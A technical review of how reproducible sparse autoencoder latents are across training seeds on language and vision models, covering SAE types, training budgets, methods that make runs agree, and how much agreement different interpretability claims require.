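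Measuring crowding, effective rank and activation overlap on the same SAEs would test this directly. For one missing latent, such as the Supreme Court latent, a researcher could find the latents in the other run that fire on the same tokens. If a small group of them, chosen using some of the text, could reconstruct the missing latent's contribution on the rest, the other run probably represents the same information in a different form. The researcher would have to limit the group's size in advance, because enough latents from even an unrelated dictionary could reproduce any direction.

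## Whether SAE type or more training removes the disagreement

Most of the overlaps reported so far come from TopK SAEs trained on 500 million to 8 billion tokens. If another SAE type or a longer run brought the overlap close to 100 percent, the meaning of unmatched latents would matter much less. More training increases the overlap, up to a point. Studies disagree about which SAE type is the most reproducible.

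### Opposite rankings

Gerasimov and colleagues compared five SAE types on the same GPT-2 layer, each with 16,384 latents. JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate firing threshold for each latent, and HierarchicalTopK SAEs use one dictionary trained to work at several values of $k$. As before, a latent is stable if it has a match in at least 95 percent of other runs and unstable if it has a match in at most 5 percent.

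| SAE type | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| ReLU | 91 | 0.856 | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.3% | 9.7% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
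| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

ReLU SAEs were by far the most stable, but with about 60 active latents they explained less variance than TopK SAEs. Gerasimov and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between stability and reconstruction. The trade-off also involves sparsity. The ReLU SAE with 91 active latents and the TopK SAE with 32 explain nearly the same variance, but 76 percent of the ReLU SAE's latents are stable, compared with 62 percent of the TopK SAE's. JumpReLU with 93 active latents equals TopK with 80 on explained variance and has more stable latents. A researcher who can accept more active latents per token can therefore gain stability with little or no loss in reconstruction.

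ReLU's lower explained variance may also have little to do with its dictionary. ReLU latents tend to fire too weakly, so the reconstruction is too small even if the decoder vectors are right. *Beyond SAEs* measured this on synthetic data by keeping each trained decoder fixed and computing better activations for every input. With 3,072 true vectors, explained variance rose from 0.66 to 0.89 for the ReLU SAE and from 0.81 to 0.92 for the TopK SAE, shrinking the gap from 0.15 to 0.04. The gap on GPT-2 might shrink in the same way, but this has not been tested.

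Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap for ReLU SAEs than for TopK SAEs on GPT-2, even at equal sparsity. Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, overlapped more than TopK SAEs too. Song and colleagues found the opposite on Pythia 160M, where TopK and BatchTopK had the highest PW-MCC of seven types, though they limit this claim to PW-MCC.

### What could explain the conflict

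The three comparisons differ in almost every respect that might matter.

| | Paulo and Belrose | Gerasimov and colleagues | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most reproducible | ReLU and Gated | ReLU | TopK and BatchTopK |
| Model | GPT-2 | GPT-2 | Pythia 160M |
| Settings compared | Similar sparsity | Several sparsity levels | Highest PW-MCC for each type |
| Score | Share of latents above 0.7 | Share that return in at least 95% of runs | Average cosine similarity |

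The average cosine and the share of pairs above a threshold can rank two SAE types differently. For example, if 80 percent of one type's pairs have a cosine of 0.9 and the rest 0.1, while 60 percent of another type's pairs have a cosine of 0.95 and the rest 0.65, the first type has more pairs above 0.7 but a lower average, 0.74 against 0.83.

This probably isn't what happened on GPT-2. If $c$ is a latent's best cosine in another run, and we ignore the rare negative values, its average is the area under the curve of matches against the threshold:

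$$\mathbb{E}[c] = \int_0^1 P(c \ge t)\,dt$$

ReLU was the most stable type at every threshold Gerasimov and colleagues tried. They plotted the stable and unstable shares instead of $P(c \ge t)$, but a type that leads at every threshold should normally lead on the average too. So the choice of score is unlikely to reverse the order on its own.

Rare latents are a more promising explanation. In the Pythia experiment, ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs had a long tail of latents that fired rarely and matched poorly, and Song and colleagues say this tail lowered the average for ReLU. The ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 can't have had such a tail, because only 0.3 percent of their latents, about 50, were unstable, and that count would include any dead latents left near their random starting directions. One possible reason for the difference is that Gerasimov and colleagues used an auxiliary loss to revive dead latents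 in the GPT-2 SAEs. Nobody has tested whether adding this loss to the ReLU SAEs on Pythia would raise their PW-MCC.

The choice of $k$ could also favour TopK, because Song and colleagues report results at its best value, $k = 20$. TopK SAEs are more stable at smaller values of $k$, so they would have scored lower at $k = 64$. This is unlikely to explain the whole conflict, because extending the trend in the GPT-2 table down to $k = 20$ gives perhaps 65 to 70 percent stable latents, still below the 81 percent for ReLU.

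The language model may matter more than any of this. Both comparisons that favour ReLU used GPT-2, as did the earlier studies in which more than 90 percent of ReLU latents recurred across seeds. The comparison that favours TopK used Pythia. Paulo and Belrose found another difference between the two models. On GPT-2, SAEs trained on MLP outputs overlapped more than those trained on the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output), but on Pythia they did not. Each ranking may therefore be correct for its own model.

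Training length is a less likely explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues trained on a billion tokens, and Song and colleagues on half as many. The ranking of SAE types can change during training. On Pythia, BatchTopK started behind Gated SAEs and later overtook them. But BatchTopK was still improving when training stopped, so a longer run might have increased its lead over ReLU.

Duplicate latents could make ReLU SAEs seem more reproducible than they are. *Beyond SAEs* found that ReLU SAEs were especially prone to learning several latents with nearly the same decoder vector, whereas TopK SAEs in some settings had many dead latents. If a common feature appears in every run and has five copies in one dictionary, nearest-neighbour matching counts five stable latents. One-to-one matching requires a separate partner for each copy, and Paulo and Belrose still found more overlap for ReLU using this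 method. Duplicates therefore can't easily explain their result, but may have enlarged the difference that Gerasimov and colleagues measured.

Synthetic data do not settle which type is better either. TopK recovered the true dictionary far better than ReLU in the test by Song and colleagues with 16 true vectors. In the larger synthetic tests of *Beyond SAEs*, ReLU did at least as well at every size:

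| True vectors | ReLU recovery | TopK recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 6,144 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| 9,216 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 12,288 | 0.37 | 0.18 |

The true vectors in these experiments are all equally common, unlike features in language. The results still show that neither SAE type is better on all data, and that experiments with 16 vectors don't reliably predict what happens with thousands.

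### An experiment that would resolve it

Researchers could settle the conflict by training ReLU and TopK SAEs on both GPT-2 and Pythia 160M, with the same tokens, the same treatment of dead latents and at least five seeds. They should compare the two SAE types twice, once with equal numbers of active latents and once with equal explained variance. For every set of dictionaries, they would then need to report both PW-MCC and the share of latents that reappear across seeds, with and without dead and duplicate latents.

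The explanations predict different outcomes. If the model is responsible, ReLU SAEs will score higher on GPT-2 and TopK SAEs will score higher on Pythia, whichever score is used. If rare latents are responsible, TopK's lead on Pythia will disappear when those latents are excluded or when both types are trained with the auxiliary loss. If the selection of settings is responsible, the lead will disappear when the two types are compared at equal sparsity.

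*Beyond SAEs* already includes much of the training needed to test this, with ReLU and TopK SAEs trained on both GPT-2 and Pythia using 500 million tokens, three seeds, three dictionary sizes and three sparsity levels. Averaged over these two language models and two vision models, both types had activations that agreed relatively well between seeds and decoder vectors that agreed relatively poorly, compared with the other standard types. This suggests that the difference between ReLU and TopK is smaller than either ranking implies, although an average over four models could hide opposite results on GPT-2 and Pythia.

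### How many latents may fire at once

Findings on $k$ conflict much less. On GPT-2, raising $k$ from 32 to 80 lowered the stable share from 62 to 50 percent and more than doubled the unstable share. Paulo and Belrose found the same trend on Pythia's MLP outputs. Explained variance rises with $k$, so choosing $k$ by reconstruction alone tends to produce a less reproducible dictionary.

ReLU SAEs follow the same pattern, with fewer stable latents at 91 active latents than at 62. Stability can't keep rising as $k$ shrinks, since too small a $k$ also hurt recovery in the synthetic tests by Song and colleagues, but nobody knows how small $k$ must be for this to happen on Pythia.

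Lim and colleagues found a much sharper drop at high $k$. After a billion tokens on Pythia-70m, 64 percent of latents were stable at $k = 64$ and 56 percent at $k = 128$, but only 3.4 percent at $k = 256$. In that last setting, 69 percent of latents were dead, meaning they never fired on the test text, and only 21 percent fired at least 100 times. Dead latents explain only part of the drop, since most of the live ones were also unstable.

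One hypothesis is that $k = 256$ is too large for this model, whose activation vectors have 512 dimensions. Even 256 random vectors span a subspace that contains, on average, half of an activation's squared length, and the SAE can choose its 256 from thousands. Many different dictionaries could then reconstruct the activations fairly well. The model also has exactly the minimum number of dimensions, $2k$, that Hillar and Sommer's uniqueness theorem requires. In the GPT-2 experiments, $k = 64$ is only a twelfth of the number of dimensions.

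Poor training is another possible cause. Lim and colleagues used the same learning rate and auxiliary loss for every $k$, and the large number of dead latents suggests that these settings didn't suit $k = 256$. Repeating the run with tuned settings, or using $k = 256$ on a model with wider activations, would distinguish the two explanations. Until then, the result from this one configuration doesn't establish a general rule about large $k$.

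### Reconstruction converges first

A researcher who watches only the reconstruction error may stop training long before the dictionary is reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25, 50 and 500 million tokens and used the largest run as a reference. They made the smaller datasets by keeping a random 1, 5 or 10 percent of the activations from each refill of the buffer. Like Paulo and Belrose, they counted a latent as shared if the encoder and decoder matchings gave it the same partner, with cosine similarities above 0.7 in both.

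For layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the results were:

| SAE type | Tokens | Same partner in both matchings | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% |
| ReLU | 5 million | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85.3% | 47.3% |

Reconstruction was close to the reference much earlier. Ghosh and colleagues measured this by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and checking how well the model still predicted the next token. The gap was modest at 5 million tokens, and at 25 million the SAEs were generally very close to the reference. Other tests, such as whether one latent can identify a concept, often changed little or moved up and down as the data grew.

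The high figures for a common partner show that the small runs had not learned unrelated dictionaries. At 5 million tokens, matched BatchTopK decoder vectors had an average cosine of 0.45, while random vectors in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would reach only about 0.1. Most latents had a recognisable but distant counterpart, which may respond to entirely different inputs. In one ReLU pair with a cosine between 0.4 and 0.6, the latent from the small run responded to medical words, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions, code and formatting.

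These numbers are hard to compare with overlaps between seeds because the runs very likely began from the same weights, which would raise the overlap. Ghosh and colleagues list three example pairs of latents, and in two of them both latents have the same number (2782 and 1507). Latent numbering is arbitrary in independent runs, so with 16,384 latents the chance of even one such match in three pairs is below 1 in 5,000. Two independent seeds might therefore share less than 29 percent at 50 million tokens.

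The number of training steps is also unclear. The SAEs process 2,048 activations at a time and use each activation once, so 5 million activations would last for about 2,400 steps and 500 million for about 244,000. But Ghosh and colleagues also say that they kept the number of steps the same for every budget, which contradicts those figures. If the smallest run did stop after about 2,400 steps, it ended before the sparsity penalty finished its 5,000-step warm-up. Its low overlap might then come from too few updates rather than too little data.

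The table doesn't show whether ReLU or BatchTopK is more reproducible either. ReLU is ahead at every budget, but the BatchTopK SAEs had 80 or 160 active latents per token, while some of the ReLU SAEs in the study had around a thousand.

Liu observed the same delay within a single training run. In the small transformer trained on arithmetic, reconstruction stopped improving by epoch 20 (an epoch is one pass over the data), while the decoder similarity of TopK SAEs kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs. Early in training, similarity between seeds was indistinguishable from that of random dictionaries. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, which seems to be from the same line of work, reports similarity within 1.5 percent of chance in runs with limited compute.

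Good reconstruction therefore doesn't show that features are reproducible or correct. On synthetic data, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* found that SAEs explained 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 9 percent of the true features. A dictionary can also be good despite poor reconstruction. With 6,144 true vectors in *Beyond SAEs*, ReLU and TopK explained almost the same variance (0.63 and 0.65), but ReLU recovered the dictionary much better (0.97 compared with 0.81).

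This is less surprising given that the reconstruction loss measures how close some combination of active vectors comes to each activation. A dictionary of 16,384 vectors allows an enormous number of combinations, so many different sets of vectors can reach a low loss before any of them has converged on directions that another run would also find.

### When more data should make runs agree

Ghosh and colleagues also prove a theorem about the conditions under which more data leads to the same features. They measure the distance between two dictionaries after the best reordering:

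$$d_D(\theta, \theta') = \min_P \|D(\theta) - D(\theta')P\|_F$$

Here $\theta$ is all the weights of an SAE, $D(\theta)$ holds its decoder vectors scaled to length one, $P$ reorders them, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The distance is zero only if the two SAEs have exactly the same decoder directions. A second distance, $d_E$, compares encoder vectors in the same way.

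Let $\hat\theta_{1,N}$ be an SAE trained on $N$ activations and $\hat\theta_{q,N}$ one trained on a random fraction $q$ of them. The theorem states that for any fixed $q$, both distances shrink to zero (in probability) as $N$ grows, given four assumptions:

- Both runs have the same objective, including the architecture, the sparsity mechanism and the weighting of the data.
- As the data grow, the average loss on each sample approaches the loss on the whole population of activations, for all possible weights at once.
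- Training gets ever closer to the lowest loss available on its sample.
- All the SAEs with the lowest population loss have the same encoder and decoder vectors, up to a single reordering, and no clearly different SAE comes arbitrarily close to that loss.

The proof is short. The first three assumptions bring both trained SAEs close to the lowest population loss, and the fourth leaves only one dictionary there, which we can call $\theta^*$. Reordering vectors doesn't change the norm, so the triangle inequality gives

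$$d_D(\hat\theta_{q,N}, \hat\theta_{1,N}) \le d_D(\hat\theta_{q,N}, \theta^*) + d_D(\theta^*, \hat\theta_{1,N})$$

and both terms on the right go to zero. Nothing in this argument requires the two runs to share a seed, so under the same assumptions two seeds would agree as well.

The assumptions about the objective and the data are reasonable for random samples but can fail when the data is chosen in other ways. Ghosh and colleagues also tried picking activations that lay far from those already chosen. At 5 million tokens, this raised the average length of the activations by 29 percent, so an SAE trained on that selection is solving a different optimization problem.

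The other two assumptions are disputed. The SAE loss is non-convex, so nothing guarantees that training approaches the lowest loss. The views in the preceding sections differ on whether a single dictionary has the lowest loss. The theorem also gives no rate, so researchers can't use it to work out how many tokens are enough. They can use it to narrow down why runs disagree. If runs with the same objective still disagree after a very large amount of data, then either training is failing to find the best dictionary or there is more than one.

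### How far longer training has gone

On language models, agreement between seeds rises with training. At $k = 64$, Lim and colleagues found that the share of stable latents followed an S-shaped curve, from 15 percent at 50 million tokens to 76 percent at a billion. These percentages are of live latents that had a match in both of the other runs or in neither. At $k = 256$, where most latents had died, the share stayed near zero throughout.

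Longer training may also reduce the loss of agreement between seeds that Paulo and Belrose found in wide dictionaries. On Pythia-410M, Liu varied the dictionary size from 1.3 to 10 times the effective rank of the activations. With enough training, all sizes converged to between 4.3 and 4.7 times the similarity of random dictionaries, and an apparent limit on width disappeared.

The scores were similar at every width, but they were not high. In 1,024 dimensions, random dictionaries with a few thousand latents would have an average best cosine of about 0.12, so these multiples correspond to a cosine of only 0.5 to 0.6. Liu's dictionaries were also much narrower, relative to the model, than those of Paulo and Belrose, which had 36 latents per dimension.

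Gerasimov and colleagues ran the longest test, training their main TopK configuration on budgets from 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell quickly at first and then levelled off, from 9.8 percent at a billion tokens to about 8 percent, or roughly 1,300 latents, at 10 billion. The stable share kept growing, but more and more slowly. Since the unstable share hardly moved, most of those gains must have come from latents that had previously appeared in only some runs.

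Longer training has therefore reduced the disagreement without removing it. Training on ten times as many tokens made little difference, which is evidence against more tokens solving the problem. But a plateau in one configuration doesn't prove that the unstable latents would remain after any amount of training, particularly as decoder similarity in Liu's transformer kept rising for fifty times as long as reconstruction kept improving.

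The plateau doesn't show which of the theorem's assumptions has failed. Comparing the final losses of the 10-billion-token runs on the same held-out activations could provide some evidence. If dictionaries with different unstable latents all reach practically the same loss, the objective probably doesn't distinguish between them, so more training is unlikely to make them agree. If some runs end with a clearly lower loss, the others haven't reached the best dictionary, and a better training method could still make the runs agree.

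## Training methods that make runs agree

Longer training has not made runs with different seeds agree, so some researchers have changed the training method. Most of their methods restrict something that an ordinary SAE leaves free, such as the directions of its decoder vectors, so that fewer dictionaries are possible. Other methods combine several runs or change the training text.

### Tying the encoder to the decoder

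An ordinary SAE learns a latent's encoder vector $e$ and decoder vector $d$ without constraining how they relate. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) requires that $\langle e, d\rangle = 1$ for every latent.

The number 1 comes from the case of a single latent. Suppose it has no biases and must reconstruct an activation $x$ exactly, so that $x = \langle e, x\rangle d$. Then $x$ is a multiple of $d$, say $x = \alpha d$, and substituting this gives

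$$\alpha d = \alpha\langle e, d\rangle d \;\Rightarrow\; \langle e, d\rangle = 1$$

When many latents fire together, good reconstruction no longer strictly requires this, because other latents also affect the encoder's input. It is still one of the conditions for passing the round-trip test exactly. To enforce it, the training code learns a free vector $a$ and computes the encoder vector from it:

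$$e = a + \frac{1 - \langle a, d\rangle}{\|d\|^2}\,d$$

The inner product of the encoder vector with the decoder vector $d$ is $\langle a, d\rangle + 1 - \langle a, d\rangle = 1$ for any $a$. The method therefore fixes only the encoder's component along $d$, which removes one degree of freedom per latent. In Pythia 160M, the encoder vector's other 767 degrees of freedom remain.

In ordinary SAEs, this product tends to be close to either 1 or 0. For one Pythia SAE, it correlated at 0.65 with how closely each latent matched a latent in a larger dictionary. In a similar comparison, it correlated at 0.32 with the quality of the latent's explanation.

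Brzozowski and Chung tested the method on Pythia 160M and Gemma-2-2B, following the protocol of SAEBench, a standard collection of SAE tests. They trained SAEs with dictionaries of about 4,000 to 65,000 latents on 50 million tokens. At equal sparsity, aligned ReLU SAEs reconstructed activations better than ordinary ones at every size. The share of dead latents fell from about 20 percent to nearly zero in the smallest dictionaries. With 500 million tokens, aligned SAEs on Gemma also reconstructed better than SAEBench's published SAEs.

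One SAEBench test measures whether removing a few latents can stop a classifier from using gender to predict a person's profession. Aligned SAEs did better on Pythia at every sparsity level. On Gemma they did slightly worse up to about 110 active latents per token, and better above that. Aligned training made reconstruction slightly worse in one case, when Brzozowski and Chung combined it with p-annealing on Pythia. P-annealing gradually reshapes the sparsity penalty until it approximates a count of active latents. At the highest sparsity levels, the language model predicted the next token slightly less well from these SAEs' reconstructions than from those of SAEs trained with p-annealing alone. A stricter rule, using the same vector for encoder and decoder, also revived dead latents but made reconstruction worse.

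The evidence on seeds is more limited. For Gemma dictionaries with about 65,000 latents, aligned training gave a higher average similarity between nearest neighbours throughout the run, and the gap appeared early. But aligned training also reduced the number of dead latents in dictionaries of this kind. Dead latents can stay near their random starting directions and lower the average, so part of the gain may come from having fewer of them. Comparing only live latents would show how much.

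### Confining decoder vectors to the data

The decoder vectors of an ordinary SAE can point anywhere. Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict each one to a weighted average of points from the data, with weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. Because a real dataset has too many points, they first summarise it with k-means clustering and use the cluster centres. If the rows of $C$ are the centres and the rows of $D$ are the decoder vectors, then

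$$D = WC + \Lambda$$

where each row of $W$ holds the weights for one latent. In the strict version $\Lambda$ is zero. In the relaxed version it is a correction of limited length, which lets each vector move slightly outside the region that the centres enclose.

On DINOv2, a vision model, matched latents from different runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.93 for the relaxed version with 2,000 latents, compared with 0.54 for TopK. Both methods explained about 89 percent of the variance.

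However, the runs did not start from independent dictionaries. The published pseudocode sets $W$ to the identity matrix and $\Lambda$ to zero, so each decoder vector starts at a cluster centre. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that every run used the same centres and therefore agreed perfectly before training began. To find out what the restriction itself contributes, they removed it and kept the starting dictionary, which leaves an ordinary TopK SAE that starts from the centres. They measured the distance between runs as 1 minus the average matched cosine:

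| SAE and starting dictionary | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: explained variance | Pythia 160M: distance | Pythia 160M: explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal, shared centres | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, shared centres | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The runs agreed most when they shared a starting dictionary and had no restriction. In another experiment on Pythia, Brzozowski and Chung gave archetypal runs the same centres but different starting weights. After 50 million tokens, the average distance to the nearest neighbour had fallen from 0.88 to 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK runs, so the restriction slowed convergence.

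They also found a problem with the similarity measure. Activations often have a large average component, which makes all the cluster centres point partly in the same direction. The average cosine between different centres was 0.36 on Pythia and 0.30 on DINOv2, and subtracting the average activation reduced both to about zero. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised their data, which would have removed this component, but according to Brzozowski and Chung the public code does not standardise it.

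These experiments cover one layer of Pythia and images of rabbits, with one choice of settings, and Brzozowski and Chung have a competing method. The experiments are good evidence that the shared start can produce the reported agreement, but weaker evidence that the restriction never helps. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on language model activations, so the restriction may also reduce reconstruction quality more outside vision models.

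### Putting the latents in order

Because a standard SAE's loss doesn't depend on the order of its latents, its early latents have no special role. Matryoshka SAEs introduce a partial order by training a few nested groups, each of which must reconstruct the activation without the latents outside it. Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, apply this to prefixes of every length:

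$$L = \sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\,\Big\|h - \sum_{j \le \ell} z_j d_j\Big\|^2$$

Here $p(\ell)$ is the weight given to the first $\ell$ latents. Matching already corrects for different orderings, so a fixed order alone would not raise the cosine similarity between runs. But if several pairs of vectors reconstruct the same data equally well, the loss also favours the pair whose first vector reconstructs the most alone.

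Wang and colleagues state a theorem that, under the spark condition and with non-negative activations, the dictionary with the lowest loss is the true one, sorted by how often each vector appears. The theorem needs a further assumption about the size of the activations. Suppose there are two perpendicular true vectors and each data point uses only one. The first appears in 60 percent of the data with activation 1, and the second in 40 percent with activation 10. A prefix of one latent leaves an average squared error of 40 if it contains the first vector and 0.6 if it contains the second. The loss is therefore lowest when the less frequent vector comes first, contrary to the theorem.

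In the main synthetic test, with 100 true vectors in 80 dimensions and activations of similar size, ordered SAEs recovered the true vectors better than TopK SAEs (0.81 against 0.48), agreed more between seeds (0.66 against 0.57) and had lower reconstruction error. This run also froze the latents one after another as training progressed. In a second synthetic test, modelled on the one by Song and colleagues, ordered SAEs were about as consistent as TopK and reconstructed the data less well.

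Across nine seeds on Gemma-2-2B, the early latents of ordered SAEs with 4,096 latents agreed more than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but the later latents and the dictionary as a whole agreed less. The advantage over Matryoshka SAEs with randomly drawn group sizes ended somewhere between latents 1,024 and 2,048. On Pythia-70M the advantage ended at about latent 128, and Matryoshka SAEs with fixed groups agreed more than ordered ones. Ordered SAEs also reconstructed Gemma's activations slightly less well and took more compute to train.

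### Learning from several runs

*Enhancing Neural Network Interpretability with Feature-Aligned Sparse Autoencoders* (Marks, Paren and colleagues, 2024) trains several SAEs in parallel and rewards them for learning similar latents, because on synthetic data, latents found by several SAEs were more likely to correspond to true features. The paper reports that this method, called mutual feature regularisation, improved reconstruction loss on GPT-2 by up to 21 percent. Training two SAEs takes twice as much compute as training one. Agreement between the two is also weak evidence that their latents correspond to true features, because the reward pushes them to agree. Comparing two pairs trained separately would be a fairer test.

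Gadgil and colleagues instead combine SAEs after training. They compared ensembles of eight SAEs with a single SAE that had as many latents as the whole ensemble. Each cell gives explained variance, followed by agreement between runs:

| Model | Larger SAE | Eight seeds, averaged | Eight SAEs trained in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GELU-1L | 0.946, 0.37 | 0.895, 0.75 | 0.961, 0.71 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.987, 0.20 | 0.929, 0.73 | 0.998, 0.68 |
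| Gemma-2-2B | 0.948, 0.27 | 0.974, 0.63 | 0.995, 0.58 |

Both kinds of ensemble agreed far more across runs than the larger SAEs did, but the larger SAEs were a weak baseline. In Pythia's 768 dimensions, the highest cosine similarity between a given vector and a few hundred thousand random ones is about 0.18, so a score of 0.20 is close to chance. Most latents in the larger Pythia SAE probably had no real counterpart in any other run.

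Comparing an ensemble with one of its members favors the ensemble, because its latents have more chances to find a match. Gadgil and colleagues score each latent by its closest match anywhere in the other four runs. Those runs contain four dictionaries when each is a single SAE, but 32 when each is an ensemble. If a latent had an independent 10 percent chance of a match in each dictionary, its chance of finding at least one would be 34 percent with four dictionaries and 97 percent with 32. Averaging SAEs doesn't change their latents, so it can raise this score without making any latent more reproducible.

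Averaged ensembles also contain many nearly identical latents. In the test that removes gender information from a profession classifier, they did worse than the larger SAE for all four pairs of professions, probably because removing 20 latents left near-copies of them behind. Ensembles trained in sequence did better than the larger SAE on all four pairs, but their members can't be trained in parallel.

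Gerasimov and colleagues' pooled dictionaries avoid these copies because a latent enters the pool only if its cosine similarity with every latent already there is below 0.7. They filled each new dictionary with the latents that reappeared most often and trained it on about 2 million tokens. Four source SAEs were enough to produce a dictionary made up mostly of latents that reappear often. A dictionary built from the least reproducible latents reconstructed worse than an SAE trained from random weights for just as long.

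On SAEBench, the results for the reproducible dictionary were mixed:

| Test | Ordinary TopK | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying a concept with one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Explanation score | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Removing a spurious cue | 0.269 | 0.258 |
| Changing one concept without affecting others | 0.107 | 0.090 |

The brief training undid some of the selection. In one example, every selected latent had a reappearance probability of at least about 0.3 before the training, but some fell below that afterwards. Gerasimov and colleagues claim that stability need not reduce explained variance, but only for dictionaries built from pools, which require several full training runs. When they changed the loss of a single run to give more weight to directions in which activations vary little, instability fell, but explained variance also fell substantially.

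Another approach is to change the training text. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) trains TopK SAEs on text that the language model generates from only its start-of-text marker, so that the text follows the model's own distribution. External text may contain material unlike the model's training data, and an SAE may learn unreliable latents for it. Gerasimov and colleagues cite the paper as reporting better agreement across seeds. Generated text may also be less varied than a large corpus and give an SAE fewer rare features to learn, which could raise agreement by making the task easier. Checking whether SAEs trained on generated text still learn latents for rare subjects would help separate these explanations.

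### Imposed and discovered agreement

A researcher can get perfect agreement by giving every run the same seed, which provides no evidence about the model. Other methods can have a similar effect in less obvious ways. Suppose that many dictionaries share the lowest value of the ordinary loss $L$, and a researcher adds a small preference $R$:

$$L' = L + \varepsilon R$$

For activations spread evenly around a circle, $R$ might favour decoder vectors near the first coordinate axis. Every well-trained run would then learn the same vectors because of $R$, although others would fit the data equally well. If $L$ alone already has one best dictionary, a small $\varepsilon$ barely changes it, and runs that find it agree because of the data.

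In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung also distinguish "stability", which is agreement at the end of training, from "stabilization", which is convergence from different starting points. They recommend plotting the distance between runs throughout training. This plot reveals a shared start, as in the archetypal experiments or Gemma Scope, but not a shared preference, because runs in the circle example would start far apart and still converge.

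A researcher can detect a shared preference by changing it and checking whether the dictionary changes too. For archetypal SAEs, this means computing new cluster centres from a different sample of the data for each run. Brzozowski and Chung's random-start runs all used the same centres, so the distance might be even larger than 0.35 if each run had its own. For ordered SAEs, the test means changing the weights $p(\ell)$.

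Aligned training is less open to the suspicion that the method itself creates the agreement. Its rule constrains the dot product of each feature's encoder and decoder vectors. Any decoder vector can satisfy the rule with a suitable encoder vector, and rotating both vectors together leaves their dot product unchanged. The rule therefore favours no direction in activation space, so decoder vectors can agree across runs only if the data or a shared starting point also contributes.

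Synthetic data, where the true features are known, can show whether a method only imposes a convention. Such a method should raise agreement between runs without improving recovery of the true features. Wang et al., Marks et al. and Fel et al. ran tests like this. Wang et al.'s results also show why agreement can't replace recovery as a measure. Their TopK SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.57 with one another but only 0.48 with the true vectors, so the runs must have shared some errors. Their ordered SAEs averaged 0.81 with the true vectors and 0.66 with one another. Independent errors would produce about that much agreement, since $0.81^2 \approx 0.66$.

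Fel and colleagues made collages of four objects, passed them through vision models and checked whether single latents could identify each object. On DINOv2, strict archetypal SAEs were 95 percent accurate and TopK SAEs 81 percent. Always answering that an object is absent would score between 56 and 80 percent, depending on how many kinds of object a dataset contains, so the improvement is large. But if the archetypal SAEs again started from cluster centres, the starting dictionary may explain the improvement. Running TopK from the same centres would show whether it does. *Aligned Training* reports no test with known features.

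If a training method produces as much agreement on a randomly initialised language model as on a trained one, most of that agreement probably comes from the method. Some agreement on the random model would be legitimate, so the useful measure is the difference between the two. Gerasimov and colleagues ran this control on ordinary SAEs but did not report it for their pooled ones, and *Aligned Training* does not report it either. The control would be especially useful for archetypal SAEs, because a random model's activations also have cluster centres that every run could share.

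If a method helps SAEs find features determined by the data, its latents should match those of ordinary SAEs, trained without the method, at least as often as ordinary SAEs match one another. Pooling comes closest to meeting this standard, because Gerasimov and colleagues choose latents by how often they recur across independent, ordinary runs. Testing the final dictionary against SAEs from seeds outside the pool would avoid counting a latent's match with its own source. For aligned training, the test would only require comparing the aligned dictionaries with the ordinary ones that Brzozowski and Chung trained alongside them.

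Failing this last test is weaker evidence than passing it, because ordinary SAEs sometimes miss the true dictionary, as the synthetic experiments show. A better method would then find different features. A match can also mislead if both methods start from the same weights. When Wang and colleagues trained ordered SAEs on two different corpora with the same seed, the average cosine similarity was about 0.8 and the order was almost identical. They suspect that the later latents had hardly moved from their starting values.

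## What counts as an adequate reproduction for each kind of claim

No SAE type, training budget or training method has yet reproduced every latent across training runs, so researchers need to know how much agreement between runs a particular claim requires. The claim that latent 12,314 in a published SAE fires on country names in Supreme Court citations requires none, because it is only about that SAE, and results from an SAE trained with another seed can't refute it. But if a researcher claims that Pythia has no feature for such names, the claim covers every SAE that anyone might train on Pythia, and dozens of runs may not be enough to support it.

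The three views of the disagreement between runs imply different standards. Their proponents haven't set out a standard for each kind of claim, so this table extends their arguments:

| Claim | Many useful dictionaries | Consistent features | Reproducible subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| A released SAE has a latent with a given behaviour | Same behaviour from the same weights | Same behaviour from the same weights | Same behaviour from the same weights |
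| The model represents a concept | Any sound method detects the concept | Most runs have a matching latent | Most runs have a latent or small group of latents that covers the direction |
| A circuit runs through named latents | Another circuit explains the behaviour as well | Matching latents return with the same connections | Matching groups of latents return with the same connections |
| Steering or ablation has a stated effect | The same vector has the effect again | Matching latents have the same effect | The direction has the same effect when rebuilt from new latents |
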